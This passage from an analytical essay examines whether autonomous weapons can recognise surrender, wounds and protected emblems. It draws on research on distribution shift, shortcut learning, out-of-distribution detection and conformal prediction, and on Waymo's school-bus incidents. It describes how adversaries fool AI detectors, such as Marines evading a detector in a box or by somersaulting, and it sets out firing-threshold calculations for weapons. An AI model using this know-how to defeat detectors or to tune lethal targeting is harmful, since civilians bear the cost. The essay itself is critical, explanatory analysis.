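In 2015, Sparrow expected machines to struggle to recognise surrender for perhaps several decades. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and to make this so clear that the enemy could not reasonably fail to notice. The signals vary between countries and between kinds of unit. A tank crew, for example, cannot raise its hands from inside the tank.

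Some parts of this task have turned out to be easier than others. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary object detector that draws boxes around tents, trucks and red crosses in video. If the box around a cross lies inside the box around a tent, the software classes the tent as marked. In trials on surrender, the detector picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands who were some way from an AK-47. A fuller version would track the sequence of someone holding a gun, putting it down and raising their hands. The published frames show that such detection is possible, but not how often it fails.

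*FlyPose* (2026) describes software that runs on a drone and marks the joints of people's bodies from heights of up to 40 metres, which should be enough to detect raised hands in many cases. With the wide lens from the earlier example, an arm at 300 metres is about one pixel wide, so a drone at that distance might detect a man but not detect that he is surrendering.

Whether a weapon can detect a protective emblem depends on its sensors. A red cross is easy to see in daylight, but an infrared camera may not pick up the colour. Devitt and colleagues note that forces have mistakenly attacked hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues propose adding radio and radar beacons that a weapon could detect from far away. A neutral body such as the Red Cross could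 issue each beacon with a digital certificate and revoke it if the beacon is misused.

They also suggest putting a radio tag in every portable weapon, so that autonomous weapons would spare anyone without a tag. The girl would then have been safe whatever anyone thought of her radio. But every manufacturer would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to tag all the rifles already in circulation. A fighter could also remove the tag from his rifle and become protected.

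Wounds are harder to recognise because there is no agreed signal for them. Hinck and colleagues point out that a weapon must distinguish a wounded soldier from one waiting in ambush, although both may be lying still. They propose training software on drone footage from the internet, but have not built such a system. The closest working systems come from medicine.

*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) tests a system meant to help medics decide whom to treat first. A drone filmed healthy school cadets acting out four injured behaviours (an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two uninjured ones, running and crawling. From video alone, the system identified the behaviour correctly 71.4% of the time. Adding heart rate, breathing, posture and movement data from chest sensors raised this to 85.7%. These figures are five sevenths and six sevenths, and nearly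 all the other results are sevenths too, so the test set was probably very small. An enemy soldier would not wear a sensor that reports to the drone attacking him, so a weapon's accuracy would be closer to the lower figure.

Another problem is that Ahmad and colleagues label crawling people as uninjured, which makes sense for cadets on an exercise. But a man with a shattered leg may also crawl, and a weapon that used this label would classify him as fit to fight.

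Ground robots can examine people more thoroughly. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry in which drones find the casualties of mock disasters and wheeled robots then drive up to them. A robot stops beside each person, records heart rate and breathing for ten to fifteen seconds, plays spoken instructions and records the answers. A small attack drone cannot do any of this in its last second and a half of flight.

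Defenders of protective software reply that it need not be as good as a medic. Galliott and Scholz argue for a minimal kind of ethical AI that only averts attacks on protected symbols and places, and on people who signal surrender. If a pilot has already decided to bomb a building, software that sometimes detects a red cross can save lives, and when it misses one, the result is no worse than it would have been without the software. This is a good argument for adding the software to weapons that people aim, but a weaker one for a weapon that finds its own targets, because no person has looked at the target first and the software may be the only protection.

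Sparrow suggests that a machine might have to recognise surrender as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He leaves open which of these three standards should apply. Selected video frames are too little evidence to tell whether a machine meets even the lowest one.

### Faked signs

Every cue becomes less useful when an enemy imitates it. Suppose one in fifty men in a village is a fighter. If all the fighters wear uniforms and nobody else does, an observer can identify them by their clothes. If they dress like everyone else, clothes don't help, and the observer knows only that each man has a one in fifty chance of being a fighter. This is as true for a camera as for a soldier, and sharper pictures will not help. Deceivers prefer to imitate the cues that observers trust most. Whoever sent the girl presumably expected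 soldiers to see a child with goats and not suspect her.

The law forbids pretending to surrender in order to attack. This is perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections to gain an advantage, and it endangers everyone who surrenders honestly afterwards. A weapon that treated every raised hand as surrender would be easy to exploit, because fighters could put their hands up when it appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. If it ignored raised hands after being tricked once, it would kill people who were really surrendering. To avoid both errors, it would have to judge whether each new group had the same intention as the last, which Sparrow considers much harder than recognising the gesture.

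He adds that drones, unlike troops, cannot take prisoners. If no troops arrive to take charge of men who have surrendered to a drone, he thinks the men may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their sincere surrender would then look the same from the air as a fake one.

Soldiers have a practical advantage because they can test a sign instead of just watching it. They can order people to drop their weapons, open their coats and come forward one at a time, and someone hiding a bomb will find these orders hard to obey. A machine could do some of this too. The robots that Hughes and colleagues built already give spoken instructions, and a drone with a loudspeaker could wait for a response because it has no crew at risk. It would need to use the right language and allow for people who are deaf, wounded or too frightened to move. A five-year-old shouted at by a machine would very likely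 run, and the software would then have to determine why.

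## How learned systems handle cases unlike their training data

Few training sets contain a small girl running away from a drone that has just shouted at her through a loudspeaker. A learned system will still give her a label, which will depend largely on how the system learned.

### Training for the average

Suppose engineers have n pictures of people, each with a correct label. A program f takes a picture x and returns a label. A loss function L scores the answer, giving about zero if the label is right and more the further off it is. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the average loss as small as possible:

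average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here y₁ is the correct label for picture x₁, and so on. Every picture has the same weight, so each type of case influences training in proportion to how often it appears.

Suppose soldiers meet a child scout once in 100,000 encounters. A million pictures that matched those encounters would include about ten child scouts. A system that got all ten wrong and was otherwise 99% accurate would score 98.999%, because those ten pictures are worth only 0.001 percentage points:

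10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 = 0.001%

Training can make the system worse at unusual cases. If a change to the program corrected its errors on all ten pictures of child scouts but caused errors on eleven pictures of ordinary fighters, its average performance would usually get worse, so training would tend to undo the change.

According to statistical theory, a system's average error in use will be close to its average error in testing if the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones and there are enough of them. But this guarantee covers only the average. If one picture in 100,000 shows a child scout, a test set of 10,000 pictures has about a nine in ten chance of containing none.

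Engineers can give rare cases more weight during training. If a rare case appears in only ten pictures and each counts as a thousand, getting all ten wrong would count as much as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. But with so few examples, the system may learn the wrong pattern, such as that people on the hillside where the pictures were taken are harmless.

### How a war departs from the data

Distribution shift, the mismatch between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use, comes in several kinds.

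Sometimes only the inputs change, which *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines as a change in how often different images occur while the correct label for each image stays the same. Snow may cover the hillside, or the army may buy a different camera, but the correct label for a child in a winter coat is still "child". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper that calls for regulating the classification software, points out that the surroundings a system learned from change the longer a war lasts. A village that was intact in the training pictures may be rubble a year later.

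The proportions of different groups can also change. Suppose 98 of every 100 people with rifles in the training data were fighters and the other two were herders. Then most of the fighters leave the area, and only 10 of every 100 people with rifles are fighters. The herders look the same as before and are still civilians, but a system that labels everyone with a rifle a fighter is now wrong about 90 of every 100 armed people instead of two.

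In other cases the meaning of a cue changes, so the same picture needs a different label. A militia may change sides and keep its old armbands. A government may order its forces to stop attacking anyone who looks under 12, which makes some previously correct "attack" labels wrong. Colijn and Podar give changes in uniforms and in legal definitions as examples. A sharper camera does not help, because the picture has not changed. Until someone retrains the system or gives it a new rule, it will keep applying the old meaning with the same confidence as before.

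Colijn and Podar report no measurements, so their paper cannot show how much accuracy a weapon would lose in practice. All of these changes would probably occur together in a real war.

### Why the rifle decides

A system can also fail because it learned an easier rule than the one its designers wanted. In 2018, Sara Beery and colleagues showed that image software could miss a cow on a beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood in places like fields. *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, a 2020 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, describes many such failures. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change.

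An obvious shortcut for a weapon's classifier is to identify fighters by their rifles. Suppose an army trains a classifier on 50,000 fighters, of whom 49,000 carry rifles, and 50,000 civilians, of whom 1,000 do. Labelling everyone with a rifle a fighter and everyone else a civilian would be correct for 98% of them. Age, role and conduct are harder to detect, and learning to use them could improve accuracy by at most two percentage points. The classifier may therefore label anyone with a rifle a fighter, including the children in Sharkey's example whom fighters force to carry empty rifles.

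An ordinary test will not reveal this. Colijn and Podar explain that developers commonly split one collection of data at random into training and test sets. The rifle is therefore as reliable a guide in the test pictures as in the training pictures, and the rule again scores about 98%.

Today's broadly trained models still rely on associations between objects and their usual surroundings. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models that associate butterflies with flowers, and others that fail to recognise objects in atypical settings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.6, an open model, wrongly identified an object as present in 56% to 65% of test pictures that showed only the object's usual surroundings. Retraining aimed at those associations reduced the figure to between 12% and 23%.

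That is a large improvement, which suggests that engineers can weaken a shortcut once they know about it. *SPELUNKA* is meant to help with the harder task of finding associations that nobody anticipated. Removing these associations also has a drawback, because surroundings are often useful evidence. A long thin object in a trench is more likely to be a rifle than the same object in a hospital, so a system that ignored the trench would miss some rifles.

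### Equal in testing, different in use

Two classifiers can both score 98% on a test even if one relies on the rifle alone and the other also uses the person's behaviour and apparent age. If the test contains almost no armed children or herders, it cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google gave the name underspecification to the problem that the training data and test score do not determine which of many possible rules a system will learn. They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models did about equally well in ordinary tests, but their performance differed when the researchers changed the conditions, for instance by altering the images.

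More recent evidence comes from Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 publicly available models that match pictures with text. One benchmark, UrbanCars, consists of artificial pictures in which a car stands against a background with another object nearby. The model has to say whether the car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The background may be urban or rural, and so may the object, which could be a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups of pictures:

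2 types of car × 2 backgrounds × 2 kinds of object = 8

Sarridis and colleagues calculate the accuracy for each group and report the lowest, which they call worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ pictures in g)

To do well on this measure, a model must recognise a pickup on a city street next to a traffic light as well as one in a field next to a cow. The table compares three models with nearly the same score on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects.

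| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, largest version | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2, largest version | 83.0% | 31.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 31.2% means the surroundings pushed the model towards wrong answers. A smaller version of MetaCLIP 2 with the same training data and image size scored 76.8%.

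These models differ in design and training data as well as in random details, so the comparison is looser than D'Amour's. An army choosing software faces the same practical problem. If it compared only the ImageNet scores of the last two models, it would see a difference of a tenth of a point and could easily buy the one that does worse on street scenes.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Defenders of learned systems can reasonably reply that a case is unfamiliar only relative to what a system has learned. A classifier trained on a few thousand military pictures may have had no example resembling the girl on the hillside, but a model trained on billions of pictures from the internet has had many examples of children, goats, radios and mountains. Only the combination is new, and a system that has learned the parts well may not need an example of every combination.

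Training data cannot include an example of every case. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether they are armed, running or in uniform, can combine in 1,024 ways. Any system used outside a laboratory has to handle combinations that were not in its training data, just as soldiers have to handle situations they have not seen before.

Broad training has clearly helped models handle changed inputs. Li and colleagues point out that blurred and noisy pictures, once a standard test of unfamiliar conditions, are so common on the internet that recent models have already learned from them. They therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding pictures as mosaics, cutting them into bent vertical lines or covering them with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 student volunteers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "boat".

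The best models matched or beat the best human at recognising objects in altered images. They did far better than people when stickers or shapes covered part of the object, and about as well on mosaics, but people did better on the most severe version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten machines on similar tests. The results are strong evidence that learned vision does not always fail when an image looks strange.

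However, the test covers only changes to the input, such as putting stickers in front of a dog, which don't change what the object is. The models did not have to work out that a familiar object had an unusual purpose. The models that Lin and colleagues tested still did much worse than people when a scene contradicted ordinary expectations.

Li and colleagues also measured whether people and machines failed on the same pictures. The results ranged from 0 to about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. A machine can therefore be more accurate than its operator and still fail on a picture the operator finds easy. The operator would have trouble predicting such failures and so knowing when to step in.

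UrbanCars comes closer to the girl's case because its hardest pictures put familiar things together in unusual ways. The 86.4% score shows that a model can handle many of these combinations. Sarridis and colleagues looked for what the better models had in common, using a rank correlation on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rankings match perfectly:

| | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
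|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Larger models were generally better at ordinary recognition but no better on the hardest group. When the researchers compared versions of a model that differed only in size, the larger version scored about four points lower on UrbanCars on average, but the score rose in nearly as many comparisons as it fell. More training data and a finer division of the picture were better predictors of a high score. The finer division may help because a model with more detail about the car can rely less on the street. A weapon's image of a person 300 metres away has little such detail.

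Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training data. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the hardest group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers' claim that curation explains the whole gap is too strong, because models trained on another curated collection of similar size averaged 62.8%, hardly more than the 62.2% for a loosely filtered one. The best collection's results also nearly match those of MobileCLIP2, a family of compact models. Many of the same models are probably behind both averages, so their design may explain part of the gap.

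If compact models can perform this well, a drone may not need a large computer to recognise things correctly in misleading surroundings. The study leaves out the biggest commercial models, which may do better. But an army would usually take a broadly trained model and train it further on its own examples of whom to attack. If nearly everyone labelled "attack" in those examples carries a rifle, the further training can teach the model to treat a rifle as the sign of a target again, even though the original model could recognise children well.

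### Military pictures from Ukraine

Military pictures are scarcer and less varied than pictures from the internet. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (September 2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does a lot of defence work, tested a tool for finding the conditions in which a classifier keeps failing. People now find these conditions by looking through the misclassified pictures for patterns, which is slow.

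The tool first runs the classifier on a set of test pictures and records which ones it gets wrong. A vision-language model then converts each picture into a long list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. For a picture of a tank, for example, the tool subtracts the average list for all tank pictures, which should leave mostly information about the surroundings. It groups pictures whose remaining numbers are similar, and a second model describes in five words what each group has in common. If a classifier failed mainly in snow, the tool should produce a group of snowy pictures with many errors.

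Alblas and colleagues first tested the tool on photographs of 93 dog breeds. The classifier identified 90% of the dogs correctly, but only 71% in a group that the tool described as blurred, low in resolution and cluttered. That group had just 14 pictures, so the low score reflects only four misidentified dogs. The researchers then added simulated snow, rain, motion blur or black patches to the pictures. Accuracy fell to 38%, and the tool identified the added damage, sorting the affected pictures into three sensible groups.

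The military test used 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on one video and 88% on another, but only 45% on the third, which was of poor quality. Together, these results give an overall accuracy of about 78%, which doesn't show how badly the classifier did on the third video.

The tool was less useful here. It put nearly all the pictures from the low-quality video in one group but described them with words such as "silhouette", "color" and "angle", without mentioning their quality. The other groups mostly matched the remaining videos, and an analyst could have sorted the pictures that way using the file names. When the researchers added two more collections of military pictures, most groups still contained pictures from only one collection.

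Vision-language models may have difficulty with military vehicles because the vehicles are rare in their training data and are shown in surroundings that vary little. If nearly every picture of a particular tank shows it in the same muddy field, software has difficulty separating the tank from the field. The same lack of variety makes a weapon more likely to learn shortcuts, such as identifying the tank by the field, and makes those shortcuts harder to find afterwards.

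The accuracy figures themselves are weak evidence of how weapons in service would perform. The vehicle classifier was a general model without extra training on military pictures, and an army would probably use a better one. All the military pictures also showed vehicles, which vary less than people do.

### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Armies do not publish error rates for autonomous weapons in combat. Driverless taxis are the best-measured comparison, because they use learned perception around the public and US companies have to report their crashes.

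Driverless cars have a very good overall record. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. The company acknowledges that no such comparison is perfect. It raises the human figure for injuries to allow for unreported crashes, but doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries, where its advantage is even greater.

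An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and a 68% lower overall crash rate. In Austin, Texas, the overall rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

In Austin, Waymo's cars also had trouble with school buses. When a bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. Every US state then requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the US road-safety regulator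 NHTSA, refers to 19 documented cases in the city. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the school district describing a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, because it had updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

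The update did not end the problem, even though the engineers knew exactly which situation they had to fix. The cars did not necessarily get worse, since the period after the update was probably much longer than the period before it and Waymo was driving more miles.

Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year in the United States, and School Bus Fleet reports that people committed the vast majority of the thousands recorded in Austin. Waymo's claim to be better than people may be true, but these totals can't confirm it, because there are far more human drivers and nobody has counted how many stopped buses each group met.

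A person's mistake can cause an automated system to fail even after its software has correctly stopped and requested help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that met a bus loading children in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop, then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

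Nobody was hurt, so the incident added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. A company's cars could pass every stopped school bus they met and keep an excellent safety record until a child stepped out and was hit. A weapon's safety record would be similarly misleading if its makers counted only the civilians it killed and not the times it aimed at a child who then walked behind a wall.

American engineers know all about school buses, so a stopped one is not strictly an out-of-distribution case. Waymo blamed a software issue for the early incidents, and NHTSA is still investigating the later ones, so there is no proof that a lack of training examples was responsible. The incidents are better evidence that a system can be far safer than people overall and still fail repeatedly in one situation that matters a great deal for children.

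Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that she had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of the Waymo. It was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, and braked before hitting her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

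A human driver might well have hit the child too, perhaps harder. But NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would take those facts as a warning that a child might run out from behind a car, and might slow down further before one appeared. Whether the Waymo should have done so is still under investigation.

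### When an enemy looks for the weak spot

Waymo's figures show that software with learned perception can drive among the public for hundreds of millions of miles and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. This record supports the case for autonomous weapons in one respect, because it is evidence against the claim that such software can never be safer than a person.

A weapon would have much less help than these cars. The cars drive the same streets repeatedly, mostly among people who want to avoid a crash, and traffic lights and road markings make the right action obvious. Their mistakes also tend to leave a record, because Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars and a regulator can demand answers. A drone that kills a child scout may destroy its own camera in the explosion, and the army that sent it may count her as a fighter.

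The biggest difference from Waymo's cars is that an enemy has every reason to look for situations that the software handles badly, while the drivers and children the cars meet are not looking for them. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre recounts a test in which engineers trained a detector on US Marines walking around it for several days, then challenged eight Marines to reach it without being noticed. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree. A newer model might recognise most of these tricks, but the Marines found gaps in the detector's training without knowing anything about its software.

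Deliberate searching undermines the assumption behind an average score. A system's overall error rate is the sum, over every kind of case, of how common that kind is multiplied by how often the system gets it wrong:

overall error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Training and testing take the shares, p, from past data. An enemy can change them. Suppose a weapon wrongly spares 1% of ordinary adult scouts but every adult scout who walks with goats, and that goats are present in one case in 100,000. Its overall error rate is about 1.001%. If the enemy notices and sends out one scout in ten with goats, the rate becomes:

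0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

Once an enemy knows which cases the system gets wrong, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group the software handles worst) is a better guide to how the weapon will perform than average accuracy, even though the software has not got worse. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that testers thought of.

Civilians are at risk as well as the weapon's owners. An army that loses soldiers to scouts with goats will want the weapon to attack people with goats, and its engineers can retrain every drone within days. The new footage would include many adult scouts but very few innocent herders labelled as such. The model could then learn to use goats as another shortcut for identifying scouts, and it would classify the next child who took a herd up the hillside as a scout, whether or not she had a radio.

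## Noticing an unusual case and holding fire

A weapon might spare that child without identifying what she was doing, if its software could detect that her case was unusual and hold fire. Engineers call this abstention. When the system is too uncertain, it either does nothing or refers the case to a person. This is the main technical answer to the critics, because designers would not have to imagine a child scout in advance. They would need only a good measure of uncertainty and a threshold for acting on it.

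### How sure a weapon should be

Let p be the probability that an attack is right, C_w the cost of a wrongful attack and C_m the cost of missing a real target. A weapon that fires is wrong with probability 1 − p, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_w. A weapon that holds fire loses a real target with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_w < p × C_m

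which rearranges to

p > C_w ÷ (C_w + C_m)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should fire only when p, the probability that the target is legitimate, is above 0.99. Engineers cannot measure the figure of 99, because it is a moral choice. If missing the target would leave a patrol in danger, a commander might raise C_m, the weight given to a missed target, from 1 to 33, which would lower the threshold to 0.75.

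The weapon could also ask a person. The standard rule for when a system should abstain from deciding is Chow's rule, from 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out for two classes. If a mistake has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of 0.2, the system should decide only when one class has a probability above 0.8. The same reasoning applies to a weapon, although its two mistakes have different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 99 for wrongly firing, 1 for wrongly holding fire and 0.3 for asking, because asking takes time. Suppose also that the person always answers correctly. The weapon should then fire when the probability that the target is lawful is above about 0.997, hold fire when it is below 0.3, and ask in between.

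All of this depends on the system reporting p accurately. Suppose nobody is available to ask and the system reports 0.995 when the true figure is 0.8. It fires because 0.995 is above the threshold of 0.99.

| | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| As the system calculates it (p = 0.995) | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| In reality (p = 0.8) | 19.8 | 0.8 |

The formula is correct, but the weapon still makes a choice about 25 times as harmful as the alternative. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates contain significant errors.

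A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To check this, engineers group its predictions by confidence. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) defines the usual measure, expected calibration error, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. This average can hide errors in rare cases. A system that always reports 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time has a calibration error of zero, even if it is wrong about every child scout in the test.

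### Scoring how unfamiliar a case is

Designers have therefore looked for a separate warning that a case is unlike those the system was trained on. The simplest is the classifier's confidence, which should be low when no label fits. Another method compares the numbers the network computes for a new picture with those for its training pictures, and flags the new picture if the two sets are far apart. Engineers can also train several models on the same task and flag any picture they label differently, or train a network to compress and rebuild familiar pictures and flag those it rebuilds badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a powerful network may rebuild unfamiliar inputs well too, so the rebuilding error is not a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

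Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of these methods don't measure unfamiliarity. Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favours one known label over the others. A program that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the feature the program uses to tell dogs from cats. Li and colleagues tested 14 models, setting the threshold so that each accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the confidence-based methods also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

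The distance score fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones. The same researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Given one familiar picture and one picture of a dog, the score ranked the dog as less familiar only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because the network's training had never required it to separate dogs from cats. A weapon's classifier that relied on the rifle shortcut could fail to separate children from adults for the same reason.

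Li and colleagues found that disagreement between models became a worse warning of unusual cases as the amount of familiar training data grew. With more data, the models agree more, even about things that none of them has learned. If five models have all learned the rifle shortcut, they will agree about Sharkey's children with their empty rifles.

An obvious remedy is to add a label for "something else" and train the system on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that knew keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then handled bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the classes it knew. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of odd pictures also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed harmlessly. A weapon trained this way might hold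 fire more often around strange objects but become worse at recognising a child in snow.

More recent detectors use models trained on images and text, which can recognise far more kinds of object. They do well on pictures that are nothing like the familiar ones. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) wrongly accepted about 18% of a set of texture photographs, but 61% of a set closer to the familiar classes. Detecting a child among adults is much more like the second task.

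Choosing a detector by its test score is risky too. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 image collections, including birds, food and satellite pictures. Every detector accepted at least 89% of the unfamiliar images in at least one collection, and the best detector on one collection was often a poor choice for another. On the bird photographs, a detector that measures how strongly a picture matches its best label accepted 2% of unfamiliar images, while one that measures how far that label stands out from the rest accepted 23%.

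De la Jara and colleagues built a detector that flags a picture if any of three scores looks abnormal. It cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 38.1% to 28.8% for one method and from 42.6% to 30.5% for another. Even with this improvement, an army relying on it would still expect to miss more than a quarter of unfamiliar cases.

### What mathematics allows

Some of these failures may be unavoidable. A system learns only from familiar cases, so it has to guess which new cases are unfamiliar. Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases reliably, though the conditions behind those proofs may not hold in practice.

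If a familiar and an unfamiliar case can produce exactly the same picture, as a herder and a scout easily could, no detector can always tell them apart. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two kinds of case never overlap. Any finite set of training pictures leaves gaps, and the pictures don't determine whether a case that falls in a gap is familiar. If unfamiliar cases always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones, a system can learn to detect them, though it may need a very large number of examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often has properties like this, but an enemy who dresses fighters as herders deliberately removes the distance between the two.

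### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes it attractive for weapons. It turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible answers:

1. Engineers run the trained classifier on perhaps 1,000 labelled pictures that it did not learn from. For each one they record how badly the correct label fitted, according to the classifier.
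2. They find a cutoff that about 90% of these scores fall below.
3. For a new picture, the system lists every label that fits at least as well as the cutoff requires. An easy picture may get only "fighter", and a difficult one "fighter or civilian".

The set will then contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the classifier is. This guarantee assumes that the new pictures and the 1,000 earlier ones are exchangeable, roughly as if someone had shuffled them all together. That assumption is unlikely to hold in a war, where the new pictures are taken in a later month and another valley, and show an enemy who has changed tactics.

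The 90% is also an average. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The method could still reach 90% overall by covering 92% of white patients and only 62% of black ones. In the paper's own test on skin conditions, the sets included the correct answer too often for harmless moles and not often enough for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. A weapon's sets could likewise include the correct answer too often for adult fighters and not often enough for child scouts. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without making assumptions about the data or giving answers too broad to be useful.

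If a weapon fires only when the set contains the single label "fighter", conformal prediction does not guarantee that the label is usually correct, as Mehrtens and colleagues show. With two labels, a system could answer "both" 90% of the time and give a single wrong label the other 10%. The set would contain the correct label 90% of the time, as guaranteed, yet every single-label answer would be wrong. Real classifiers give much more reliable single-label answers, but this is due to their own accuracy and not to conformal prediction. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend selective classification, which can guarantee the accuracy of the answers a system gives when it does not abstain, though again only while the data stay the same.

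When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumour classifier to images from other clinics, coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored it. An army could do the same after entering a new area, but it would first need images of 1,000 people there whose status it knew.

How far coverage falls is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks in predicting sales and shipping records before and during the Covid pandemic. All eight had a coverage target of 90% and went through the same disruption, but coverage dropped by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard alarms for changed data went off on all eight, so they did not distinguish the harmless change from the severe one. The study did not use pictures of people, but a commander whose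 alarm shows only that conditions have changed would face the same difficulty.

### Models that seldom admit doubt

A vision-language model can express doubt in words instead of through a score. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether such models do so when they should. It used 1,404 pairs of simulated videos in which balls drop through pegs or objects collide. One video in each pair shows the outcome, while in the other a wall hides it or the video stops before anyone could know it. The test also included some questions that had no answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that was not in the video.

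| Model | Declined to answer unanswerable items, unprompted | After being told it could | Wrongly declined answerable items, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% and 4.3% |
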